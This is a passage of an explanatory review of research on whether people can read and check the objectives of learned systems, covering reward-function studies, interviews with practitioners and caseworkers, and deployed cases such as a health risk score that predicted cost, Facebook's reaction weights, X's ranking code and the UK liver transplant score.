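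The scoring was also more lenient for rewards. A reward function counted as correct if the behaviour in the video was among the best possible, even if other behaviour tied with it, and 8.9% of the reward answers involved such ties. A goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong. Without the ties, about 38% of rewards were still correct in the main study, compared with 18% of goals. The study therefore provides no evidence that laypeople write goals more accurately than rewards, but the apparent advantage of rewards depended mainly on the videos.

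This accuracy took more time and effort. In the main study, participants spent an average of 149 seconds writing a reward function, compared with 82 for a goal, and rated its mental demand at 12.7 out of 20, compared with 9.4. Most of the correct reward functions also contained more non-zero scores than they needed. The extra scores did not harm the behaviour, but they could mislead a later reader, as shaping rewards can.

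Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Nothing in their tasks happened by chance and the robots could not get stuck in loops, so much of what went wrong in Hungry Thirsty could not happen here. The tasks also involved only six or seven facts, so participants could consider every one, which they couldn't do for a taxi in city traffic.

### How to measure understanding

Choosing between videos is one way to test whether someone understands a reward function. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* gives formulas for two others, which follow Sanneman and Shah's distinction between knowing the features and planning with them.

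The feature-ranking score measures how closely a person's ranking of the features matches the true ranking. Each ranking implies a set of pairwise comparisons, and the score is the number of comparisons that appear in both sets, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a taxi's objective gives the most weight to crashes, then time, then comfort, and a passenger ranks them crashes, comfort, time. The two rankings share two comparisons and contain four different ones in total, so she scores 2/4, or 0.5.

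The best-demonstration score asks the person for the best plan she can find and compares its return with the best and worst possible returns:

BD = 1 − (R_best − R_person) / (R_best − R_worst)

The passenger who draws the taxi's direct route instead of the detour gets 10 of a possible 15 points, a share of 0.67. But if the worst outcome is a crash before the taxi moves, with a return of −20, the range from worst to best is 35 points. She lost 5 of them, so her best-demonstration score is 1 − 5/35, or about 0.86. A very bad worst case therefore makes ordinary mistakes look small, and scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

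*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) tested four measures of how well people understand an objective and analysed which scores rose and fell together. The measures formed two groups, one for knowing the features and weights and one for knowing the resulting behaviour. This supports treating the two as separate abilities, so a company that tests only whether customers can name the terms of an objective does not find out whether they can predict what it does.

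*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that people understood reward functions less well, and reported more workload, when the functions had more features. Showing people the rewards directly worked well at every level of complexity, but giving them all or nearly all of the information increased their workload. In the most complex settings, grouping related features lowered the workload and worked better than every other approach except showing the rewards directly.

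In the published version of the information-bottleneck study, Sanneman and Tucker (2024) gave people maps of a five-by-five grid in which each square was worth between −1 and 1 point. The maps grouped the squares into one to eight regions. Some groupings followed the rewards closely, while others, such as vertical strips, often did not. The researchers measured how much accuracy each map lost by calculating its distortion, the average squared error from predicting a square's value from its region.

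The researchers analysed answers from 45 people. Those with more distorted maps ranked the squares less accurately and found worse paths. On the line they fitted to the results, the path score fell from about 1 with an undistorted map to about 0.58 at a distortion of 0.2. More detailed maps also went with a higher workload, although in one of the two grids the trend was too weak to rule out chance.

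A second experiment replaced the squares' values with colours. Participants saw a chart of the colours' values, then planned a path through a separate grid of coloured samples. Better charts still helped them rank the colours, but the researchers found no reliable effect on their paths. Sanneman and Tucker suggest that some people found the best path by luck and that others struggled with the extra step of applying the chart to the grid. A passenger with a formula and a street map would likewise have to apply the formula to the map.

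### Explanations of a trained system

The people in these experiments studied only the objective. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested how well people understood a system that had already been trained on an objective. Their 124 participants, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course, watched a system play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four targets at each of 14 decision points.

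The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw only the game and the score. Another also saw reward bars, which split the system's estimate of its future score into six types, such as damage to an enemy fort or to a friendly one. A third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect those estimates, and a fourth saw both. Participants had to predict each attack before seeing it and its explanation, so they could use only what they had learned from earlier decisions.

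At the end, people who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better accounts of how the system worked than those who had seen neither. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the system tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the reward bars. All eight people who noticed a flaw in its estimates had also seen the bars. The flaw was that the system predicted penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked an enemy, because it had made random attacks during training and some of them hit friendly units.

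When the system's choice was counterintuitive, no group predicted it better than chance (25%). At one decision, 77% of participants wrongly expected the system to attack an enemy tank that was weak or threatened a friendly unit. Nobody's predictions seemed to improve over the 14 decisions. In several easy cases, at least 75% of the participants who received no explanation still predicted correctly.

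More information sometimes made predictions worse. At three decisions, the people who had seen both kinds of explanation predicted least accurately, and those who had seen neither predicted best. Some of the people with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen, while someone without explanations could just guess that the system would attack the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer analysis of the same experiment, reports that the combined explanation also required disproportionate mental effort.

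The reward bars showed the system's estimates of future rewards. These estimates may be wrong, as the eight observant participants discovered. People given a formula and correct weights might have done better or worse. Most participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours, so people without that experience might do worse.

### Formal rules instead of rewards

A designer might try to avoid the problems with rewards by using explicit rules in temporal logic, which researchers often describe as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors.

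They then ran their own test, with 62 people acting as inspectors. Each inspector saw positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid and rules for the blue team. For example, a rule might require blue to reach the flag within a certain number of steps and never touch a red player. The inspector had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey them.

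The inspectors were right 45% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. Depending on the question, an inspector saw the rules as formulas, in English or as a decision tree. People preferred the English, but format had no detectable effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the only difficulty. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

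The inspectors also tended to approve rules they should have rejected. Their answers were mostly right when the rules guaranteed a win, but mostly wrong when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For someone checking a system's safety, this is the worst kind of error because dangerous rules look acceptable.

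Earlier studies had tested only people with some training in formal methods. In one that Siu and colleagues cite, students on a specification course recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time. In another, people who knew temporal logic did better than Siu's inspectors, but they had the easier task of deciding whether a single run obeyed a rule. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers, they found signs of the same bias towards approval.

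Siu's inspectors were new to the task and faced no penalty for mistakes, so experienced inspectors with more at stake might do better. The experiment also did not compare rules with rewards on the same problems. Formal rules may still help a computer check a system. But on this evidence, publishing rules instead of a reward function would not make a company's system much easier for people to check.

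### Why the results differ

Between them, the experiments seem to show that laypeople can read objectives almost perfectly and that experts can barely check them. But they gave people very different problems:

| Experiment | People | What they had to do | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues | 15, mostly without AI training | Choose which of three videos a reward function would produce | 91% | 33% |
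| Rani and colleagues | 15, mostly without AI training | Write a reward function for the behaviour in a video | 47% | Not known |
| Booth and colleagues | 30 with training | Write a reward function that works in every layout of a game | 47% | Not known |
| Muslimani and colleagues | 11 practitioners | Choose the better of two reward functions, without help | 65% | 50% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 124 without AI training | Predict which of four targets a trained system would attack | From under 25% to over 75%, depending on the decision | 25% |
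| Siu and colleagues | 62, some with training | Decide whether rules guarantee a win | 45% | 33% |

Part of the difference comes from the size of the task. Rani's readers dealt with a handful of facts and no chance events. Booth's experts had only four numbers to choose, but those numbers had to work over 200 steps with random thirst and 12 possible layouts. Moving the food further away cut the experts' success from 83% to 47%. The number of layouts, chance events and steps may therefore matter more than the length of the formula.

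The experiments also tested different abilities. Rani's readers needed to find one video that fitted the objective. Siu's inspectors had to rule out every plan that could lose, and Booth's experts had to make sure that no unwanted policy scored higher than the one they intended. Both of these tasks meant searching for faults that nobody had pointed out, which is harder than recognising behaviour.

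The effect of training is harder to assess, because only Siu's experiment gave the same problems to people with and without relevant training. There, training helped a little. Rani's laypeople and Booth's experts both wrote correct reward functions about 47% of the time, but the experts had a much harder task, so the similar rates don't show that training is useless. Experts can also be overconfident, so a company can't assume that its engineers would have noticed what its customers missed.

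In all the reading tests, the researchers supplied the standard for a right answer, such as winning the game or matching the expert's ranking. Real users must compare an objective with what they themselves want. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) comes closer to this by examining whether people without expertise understand mathematical definitions of fairness in hiring well enough to criticise them, and how their understanding relates to their opinions of the definitions. But a fairness definition is usually a standard for judging a system's decisions, and people can understand it without knowing what else the system optimises.

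Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would test the claim most directly. Passengers, cyclists and engineers would all read the same realistic driving objectives, some sound and some with known faults, such as a missing reward for arriving or a crash penalty that is far too small. They would say what, if anything, they objected to, without seeing a list of possible behaviours. Researchers could use the sound objectives to check whether people who found faults were just objecting to everything, and the faulty ones to check whether people approved too readily. A control group would watch the car drive without seeing its objective. If the people who read the objectives found no more faults than the control group, publishing the objective would have done little to help them spot problems.

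## Interviews with developers, customers and front-line users

Researchers decide what counts as a right answer in laboratory experiments, but on a real project someone has to work out what the system is for, and managers, customers and data scientists may disagree. Several researchers have interviewed or observed the people who do this work and the people who use the results.

### Customers and performance measures

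Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists for about an hour each. Two worked in research, one in the car industry and one in finance. The one in the car industry, who had more than 20 years' experience, said that customers "don't understand the performance measures". He also said that a project needs clear requirements to succeed, especially a specified measure for evaluating the model; his customers therefore have to agree at the outset to a measure they don't understand.

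His example was a model that looks for women aged 20 to 40, who make up 15% of a population. Its precision is 60%, so 60 of every 100 people it picks belong to the group. Forty mistakes in a hundred may look poor, but picking 100 people at random would find only about 15 such women. The model does four times better than chance, a ratio that data scientists call lift:

lift = precision / base rate = 0.60 / 0.15 = 4

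The base rate is the share of the whole population that belongs to the group. The same precision can be impressive or worthless depending on the base rate:

| Base rate | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 60 |
| 15% | 60% | 4 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 60% | 60% | 1 (no better than chance) |

The data scientist often prefers lift because most people don't realise that precision depends on the base rate. But lift can mislead too. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, a test with a lift of 40 has a precision of only 4%, so 96 of every 100 people it flags are healthy. A hospital might care about lift when choosing between tests, but a patient whom the test has flagged needs to know its precision. Neither measure shows how many cases a model misses. In a population of 1,000 with 150 women in the target group, a model that picked five people and got three right would also have a precision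 of 60% and a lift of 4, but it would miss the other 147 women.

Vogelsang and Borg did not interview any customers, so the remark about them is one supplier's opinion of his clients. The data scientist in finance was more encouraging. He said his team often restricts its models so that it can explain them. He added that customers usually favour this even though it makes the predictions less accurate, so those customers evidently want to understand what they are buying.

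Practitioners can also misread the measures. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports interviews with people who work with machine learning in industry. One interviewee said that a model is fair if its accuracy is above 80%. But a model can be 90% accurate and still be wrong about every member of a minority that makes up 10% of the population. A single remark doesn't show how common this mistake is, but it shows that customers can't always rely on the supplier to explain an accuracy figure correctly.

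### Writing down what people need

Abeywickrama and colleagues' complaint that optimisation measures replace stakeholders' needs is about an earlier stage, when developers decide what a system should do. Sometimes the only stated requirement is that the system match what people already do, such as software for reading medical scans agreeing with an expert radiologist. Agreement is easy to score, but it leaves out what the radiologist was trying to achieve. Existing ways of working often depend on people interpreting the rules, and gaps can appear when a system takes over those decisions.

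Stakeholders' needs can also conflict. An automated car in a crowded market square is safest if it waits until the way is completely clear, but it makes better progress if it creeps forward. Someone has to decide how much risk the progress is worth, and measuring the risk or the progress isn't enough to decide this.

These arguments are plausible, but they are judgements that Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote up after a September 2021 workshop of researchers in the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. They did not collect figures on how developers specify systems, and they cite one earlier conference paper for the claim that developers "often" rely on optimisation measures.

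*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) gives a count, though only for one project. Its researchers followed a public body's text-classification system for 15 months and reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria that had guided the work. The people involved had formalised only 40% of them. They accepted the system on a mixture of technical measures, expert judgement and political assessment, without a shared threshold, and did not evaluate it in use. This complicates the workshop's complaint, because people did apply considerations other than technical measures. However, an auditor who asked for the written requirements would have missed more than half of these requirements and criteria.

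Developers of systems based on language models increasingly write requirements directly as tests, including reference datasets, scoring rubrics and rules about what score is good enough, according to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026). A customer may find it easier to judge a sample answer than a recall figure. But if the tests replace a written statement of what the customer wants, any need that nobody turned into a test goes unrecorded.

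### How a business aim became a credit score

The developers of a predictive model must choose its target variable, the quantity it learns to predict. Training reduces the model's errors on that quantity, so this choice determines much of the objective. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) traces one such choice at a large American e-commerce and media company, where one of the two researchers worked as a data scientist for six months and conducted more than 50 interviews with staff.

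A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history. A project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The meaning of quality changed as the project went on:

| What made a lead good | Why the team moved on |
|---|---|
| It brought the dealer business | Staff disagreed about how to measure this. Some suggested the person's salary, others whether the dealer had the desired car in stock |
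| A particular dealer was likely to finance it | Few dealers told CarCorp which loans they had approved |
| The person had a high credit score | CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, as ranges that differed between suppliers |
| The person's credit score was above 500 | The model did barely better than a coin flip |

Each change had a practical reason. CarCorp could not legally get exact credit scores without people's consent, so it used score ranges. One supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500, and a data scientist was struggling to reconcile these overlapping ranges when business analysts suggested a cut-off at 500. Market research and word of mouth indicated that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. With only two categories, most of the overlaps no longer mattered.

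But many people fell in the range 476–525, which straddles the cut-off. The team tried adding free tax data by postcode, which didn't help. It considered buying a commercial dataset, but could not tell whether the data would be useful without buying it. Two months later, the company halted the project.

Salary and the desired car dropped out of the definition early, followed by the differences between dealers. If CarCorp had matched leads to dealers, someone with a score of 480 might still have reached the dealer most likely to accept her. With the cut-off, CarCorp would not have recommended her to anyone, even if dealers had financed people like her before. None of the definitions included whether a loan would be good for the borrower.

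Passi and Barocas did not see the team explicitly debate the ethics of these choices, and they do not conclude that the last version was the worst. Matching would have followed the dealers' past decisions, including any prejudice in them, whereas the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they would otherwise have overlooked.

A business analyst later explained the project's failure by the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another, and did not mention the difficulty of defining a good lead. By then the team was treating its stand-in for a good lead as the problem to solve. If CarCorp had published the final objective, readers would have learned that the model predicted scores above 500, but not that the aim was to keep dealers as customers or that the team had wanted a different target and lacked the data.

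This was a single project that never produced a working model, and Passi and Barocas chose it because it showed the negotiation especially clearly. They write that they saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) reports something similar, based on interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare. These data scientists constructed target variables by "making do" with the data they already had, and reformulated the problem to balance competing criteria.

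Choices like the cut-off at 500 can also hide policy decisions. In November 2024, 78 people from universities, government and industry discussed this at a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation. Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, summarise the participants' view that measurement decisions often contain value judgements, which look objective once they are part of an algorithm. Software that learns from past decisions loses nuance because it reduces many considerations to a few measurable outcomes. Participants also pointed out that no "code court" exists to rule on whether a program implements a policy correctly.

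The workshop's findings come from note-takers' records of the sessions. The organisers invited holders of grants for research on accountable software and others interested in the topic, so agreement among participants is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. CarCorp is still a good example of the problem, because a shortcut for handling messy data would have determined which borrowers the company recommended to dealers.

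### Child-welfare workers and their risk scores

People who use a system may know its purpose better than its developers do. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed workers at a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Nine screened calls about suspected abuse or neglect, and four were supervisors who decided which cases to investigate. A learned system gave each case a score from 1 to 20.

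The workers mainly wanted to know whether a child was in danger now. The score predicted the risk of certain outcomes over the next two years, particularly the child's removal from home by the authorities. The designers had chosen this longer period to complement the workers' focus on immediate safety. Some workers accepted the idea but did not know how to combine the two kinds of risk, and others thought long-term predictions had no place in their decision.

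One call screener objected that only the agency can remove children, so its own involvement raises the risk that the score predicts. The agency had told the screener very little about the model, yet this was a precise criticism of a proxy. The workers could see that the model's target differed from their goal because they knew the goal from their daily work.

The county's workers found it harder to work out how the system calculated the score. The county published documents about the model online, but deliberately gave its workers little information because it feared they would manipulate the inputs. The workers made a game of guessing the scores and sometimes ran a case twice, with and without a particular relative, to see what changed. Their guesses were often accurate, but some of their theories were wrong. For example, many thought that more people in a report meant a higher score, when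 the model gave the number of children a negative weight. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

Workers who recognised a problem had little power to fix it. A supervisor had to use a special override procedure to reject a case with a score of 18 or more, and an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often this happened. Some workers said they sometimes followed a high score against their own judgement. When they reported scores that looked wrong, the replies tended to explain why the scores were right.

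Overall, the workers' decisions still reduced the racial disparities in the system's recommendations, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the GroupLens research lab's account of a companion study.

Better training and a clearer display might help caseworkers understand the score. Douglas County, Colorado, gave its caseworkers three hours of training on a similar tool, and the screen showed the predicted chance of removal for each score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings in which caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment, some with access to the score and some without.

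The caseworkers talked about the scores but never about the percentages they represented. A score of 20 out of 20 meant a 35% chance of removal from home within two years, although it sounds close to certain. Scores below 9 meant a chance of less than 5%. One caseworker said of a score of 12, "I don't know what that means." Others assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records.

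Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. Caseworkers usually explained away surprising scores by pointing to facts the tool lacked. It often did lack relevant facts, since it didn't use the details of the new report. The training did not cover the technical details, so a fuller explanation might have worked better. The recordings also date from soon after the tool's introduction, when caseworkers had had little time to learn from experience.

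### Who speaks for the users

Much of the evidence about customers and users comes from developers. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* reviewed 141 studies and found that researchers had identified many of the field's problems through surveys and interviews. It called for follow-up experiments and case studies. In child welfare, *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) found only one study in its collection that had asked workers about their concerns and needs. The later studies in Allegheny and Douglas counties examined workers directly, but not the families whom the scores described. Passi and Barocas likewise interviewed the company's staff, not the borrowers.

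The samples are too small to show how many customers misunderstand precision or how many projects drift from their original aim as CarCorp's did. However, following a project for months can reveal where a consideration disappeared and why, which an audit of the finished formula usually can't. At CarCorp, most of the original aim was lost before the team had a model to test, so better explanations of the model would have come too late to restore it.

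People also don't always describe their own behaviour accurately. One Allegheny call screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but Kawakami and colleagues watched the same worker switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score. The worker explained, "I have to recommend it", although the score was too low to make an investigation mandatory.

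## Deployed systems with a written objective

CarCorp halted its project before the model could affect anyone, but other systems with a written objective have affected millions of people. US hospitals use a risk score to choose patients for extra care, Facebook and X rank posts by formula, and the UK's transplant service uses a score to decide who is offered a liver. In each case the goal was fairly clear, but critics later found that the objective differed from it.

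Such cases become public because something went wrong. They can show how a flaw stays hidden but not how common flaws are, because few people write about a system whose objective matched its intended goal.

### A health score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help to prevent flare-ups and hospital stays. Places are limited, so staff need to know whose health is likely to get worse. Impact Pro, which the UnitedHealth subsidiary Optum sells to hospitals, gives each patient a risk score for this purpose. In 2019, the physician Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues reported in *Science* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

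The cause was the target variable. No health dataset has a column called "future health needs", so the developers trained the model to predict the cost of a patient's care. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) concede in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use such tools, that this seems reasonable because sick people generate costs. But sick people generate costs only if they get care. Suppose two patients have equally severe heart failure. One sees a specialist regularly, and her care costs $9,000 a year. The other has poor insurance and no car, and her care costs $5,000. A model that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the second patient far lower. In the United States, Black patients are more often in the second patient's position. They face more barriers to care, and there is evidence that doctors recommend less treatment for them.

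To find this out, the researchers needed insurance claims, which produce the scores, and medical records, which show how ill people are. They had both for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large health system. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary of the study, reports that at the score that would automatically identify a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The Black patients also had more severe hypertension, diabetes and kidney failure.

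The researchers then estimated who would have been selected without the bias. They removed the healthier white patients from above the cut-off and replaced them with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. A made-up example with four places shows the procedure:

| Rank by predicted cost | Patient | Chronic illnesses | Selected by the score | Selected after the swaps |
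|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Black | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | White | 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | White | 2 | Yes | No |
| 5 | Black | 5 | No | Yes |
| 6 | Black | 4 | No | Yes |
| 7 | White | 1 | No | No |

The first swap replaces the white patient who has two illnesses with the Black patient who has five, and the second replaces the patient who has three with the one who has four. After that, no unselected patient is sicker than any selected patient. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that in the real data, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

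This calculation covers only who gets a place, not how much the extra care would have improved anyone's health. It also measures need by counting diagnosed chronic illnesses, which is another proxy because patients must see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap is larger than the estimate.

When the researchers changed the target so that the model also predicted chronic illnesses, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score fell by 84%. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reports this as a drop from nearly 50,000 missed chronic conditions to 8,000.

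Hospital staff had little chance of noticing the flaw. The playbook describes a manager asking a hospital team which variable its "risk engine" predicts. The confused team answers that it predicts risk. The manager has to read the developer's promotional material carefully to learn that it predicts cost. This example is invented, but Obermeyer says in his written testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), that many developers of cost predictors claim to predict "health risks" or "health needs". Correct labels would have given the staff the information they most needed, without any mathematics.

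Routine technical checks would have been falsely reassuring, because the model predicted cost accurately for both groups and did not use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues write that no basic check can reveal a wrong target. Someone has to say what the system should predict, find data on it, and compare the system's output with that data.

Doctors rarely have such data. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, makes this point about the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. An outside test on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The model was poor at predicting its target, which is a different fault from Impact Pro's. Doctors overlooked it because they see one patient at a time and can't judge a score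 across a whole population, which is also true of Impact Pro. Patients see even less, and those the score excludes may never hear of the programme.

After the study appeared, New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, demanding that it show the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) quotes the company's reply that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, and forecasts of spending were useful to hospitals because new contracts with insurers made them bear part of the financial risk of their patients' care. The mistake was using the forecast to decide who needed help. The company also said that the product drew on more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care, which doctors could address.

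Optum worked with the researchers on a fix, and two US senators wrote to major insurers. But Obermeyer told the Senate committee in February 2024 that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. He co-founded a company that evaluates medical algorithms, so he is not neutral, but he has also worked with regulators and knows the market well. He proposes that public health programmes pay only for products whose developers state plainly what the products predict, and that someone test those predictions on independent data. Developers could keep the inner workings secret.

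*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The playbook offers broader but less systematic evidence. It draws on work with dozens of organisations, where models with the wrong target were far more common than models that had the right target but predicted it poorly. For instance, clinics try to predict which patients will choose not to turn up, but their data record every missed appointment, including those by patients who had no way to get there. Emergency departments want to see patients with critical conditions first, but a common triage index partly reflects how many resources a patient is likely to use, which varies with race and insurance.

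Researchers asked emergency doctors and nurses at one large hospital which conditions they would least want to miss, then looked for those conditions in the records. The triage index had caught them much more often in white patients than in Black patients. Organisations that invite experts on bias to examine their systems are not a random sample, so these examples can't show what share of medical algorithms have the wrong target.

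### Facebook's points for anger

In 2018, Facebook adopted a ranking system called Meaningful Social Interactions. It was meant to improve people's experience by favouring posts that led them to interact. Since a computer can't directly measure whether an interaction is meaningful, the system gave points for actions such as likes, comments and emoji reactions.

Facebook added the "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reactions to the like button in 2016. From 2017, its ranking formula counted each of them as five likes. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reported this from internal documents seen by The Washington Post. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that a reaction signals a stronger emotional impression than a like because it takes an extra step.

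A post gets one point for each like and five for each angry reaction, so 300 angry reactions add more to its score than 1,000 likes. A person who clicks "angry" may be objecting to the post, but her click helps it reach more people. According to an article carried by Canal Meio, the five reactions had equal weight whatever the context, so a violent image that made many people angry could get a boost.

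*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a newsletter's account of the leaked documents, reports that the formula could give posts with live video up to 600 times the weight of other posts, until the company cut the maximum to 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A post's total score had no upper limit, which weakened the penalties Facebook applied. If a penalty halved a score of 100,000, for example, the post would still have 50,000 points and rank above an ordinary post with 2,000.

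In 2018, Facebook's own researchers found that posts that drew many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. When the company reduced the weight of those reactions, such posts spread less. Users also said in surveys that they disliked seeing angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook eventually cut the weight of angry reactions to zero.

People outside Facebook could see only the apparent effects of the new ranking. Nieman Lab describes a 2019 report which found that the ranking had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that "angry" dominated the reactions on many pages. But people might have been angrier in those years anyway, and nobody outside the company could change the weight and see what happened. Facebook could, so its internal evidence is much stronger.

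A company spokesperson said that Facebook had tested several versions of the ranking system before launch and done significant research. This work could still have missed the fault, because if the tests counted interactions, a post that enraged people would have looked like a success.

The public learned the weights from leaked documents, years after Facebook had set them. People then needed no technical knowledge to see why five points for anger might be a bad idea, so secrecy had been a much bigger obstacle than mathematics to understanding this part of the objective.

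### What X's published code reveals

X, formerly Twitter, first published its code voluntarily in March 2023. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, from the newsletter helloai, describes the 2023 system as a sprawl of separate services with hundreds of hand-engineered features. According to the newsletter, the weights at the time included about 75 points for a reply that the post's author engaged with and about −369 for a report to the moderators.

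The system didn't simply count these actions as they happened. It estimated the probability that a particular user would take each action, multiplied it by the action's weight, and added up the results. The following example uses the two weights and invented probabilities:

| | Chance of a reply that the author engages with | Chance of a report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 2% | 0.1% | 0.02 × 75 − 0.001 × 369 = 1.13 |
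| Post B | 4% | 0.6% | 0.04 × 75 − 0.006 × 369 = 0.79 |
| Post B, with a lower estimate for reports | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04 × 75 − 0.004 × 369 = 1.52 |

Post A ranks above post B at first, but ranks below it if the estimated chance of a report on B falls by 0.2 percentage points. Someone who knows both weights exactly still can't tell which post a user will see first, because the order depends on small differences between probabilities that only the trained model provides.

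The weights showed what the company valued, and other parts of the code were revealing too. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann, a media researcher in Hamburg, says that earlier versions openly showed preferences for Elon Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican over Democratic posts. He says only that these could have influenced people's feeds, but outsiders could read and question the code that contained them.

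X replaced this system with one built around a neural network. On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish the new code within seven days and again every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. The code appeared on about 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The new system collects posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere, then ranks them with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. An update on 15 May, described in xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026), added a trained model, components for advertising and a program that runs the whole process from finding posts to ranking them.

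An unofficial guide by dicemanorama (2026) explains that the network predicts the probabilities of 19 kinds of action, which the system again combines in a weighted sum, with negative weights for unwanted actions. The guide includes a simulator in which readers set the probabilities and see how the score changes. This is a good way to learn how the sum works, but it can't help anyone predict how a real post will perform, because readers have to invent the probabilities that the network would supply.

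Wiedemann considers the new code less transparent than it seems. In the old system, an engineer who wanted to favour certain authors might have written a rule that others could find. A network can learn a similar preference from its training data without anyone writing it down. The preference is spread across a huge number of learned parameters, and the code that runs the network looks the same with or without it.

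Outsiders can also investigate by running the published trained model on pairs of posts that differ in only one respect, such as the author's party, and comparing the scores. The results apply to X's feed only if the published model behaves like the one X uses. *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026) describes the published model as small and says that X withheld the production weights, the learned numbers in the network that ranks real feeds. This analysis is weak evidence, however, because it relies largely on several language models' interpretations of the code on the day of its release.

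To test the published system properly, researchers would ask volunteers for the posts that X showed them and the data that X holds on their past behaviour, then check whether the published model put the posts in the same order. A close match would show that specialists could predict the ranking. It would help ordinary users much less, because they can't run the model and still wouldn't know why a post had appeared. A single leaked number about how Facebook weighted reactions gave users something more definite to object to than X's much larger release did.

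### The UK's liver transplant score

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, was more open about its objective than Optum or Facebook. On 20 March 2018, it introduced a national scheme for offering livers from brain-dead donors. For each available liver, the scheme calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for patients on the waiting list. The score is meant to direct the liver to the patient who would gain the most from it. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped remained under a separate scheme, which offers them to transplant centres instead of named patients.

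Statistical models fitted to past patients estimate how long each person would live with the liver and without it. The score counts only the next five years:

benefit = expected years alive in the next five with a transplant − expected years alive in the next five without one

In this invented example, two patients are waiting for the same liver:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
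| Years alive in the next five without a transplant | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Years alive in the next five with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Benefit score | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Years gained over a whole lifetime | 30 | 12 |

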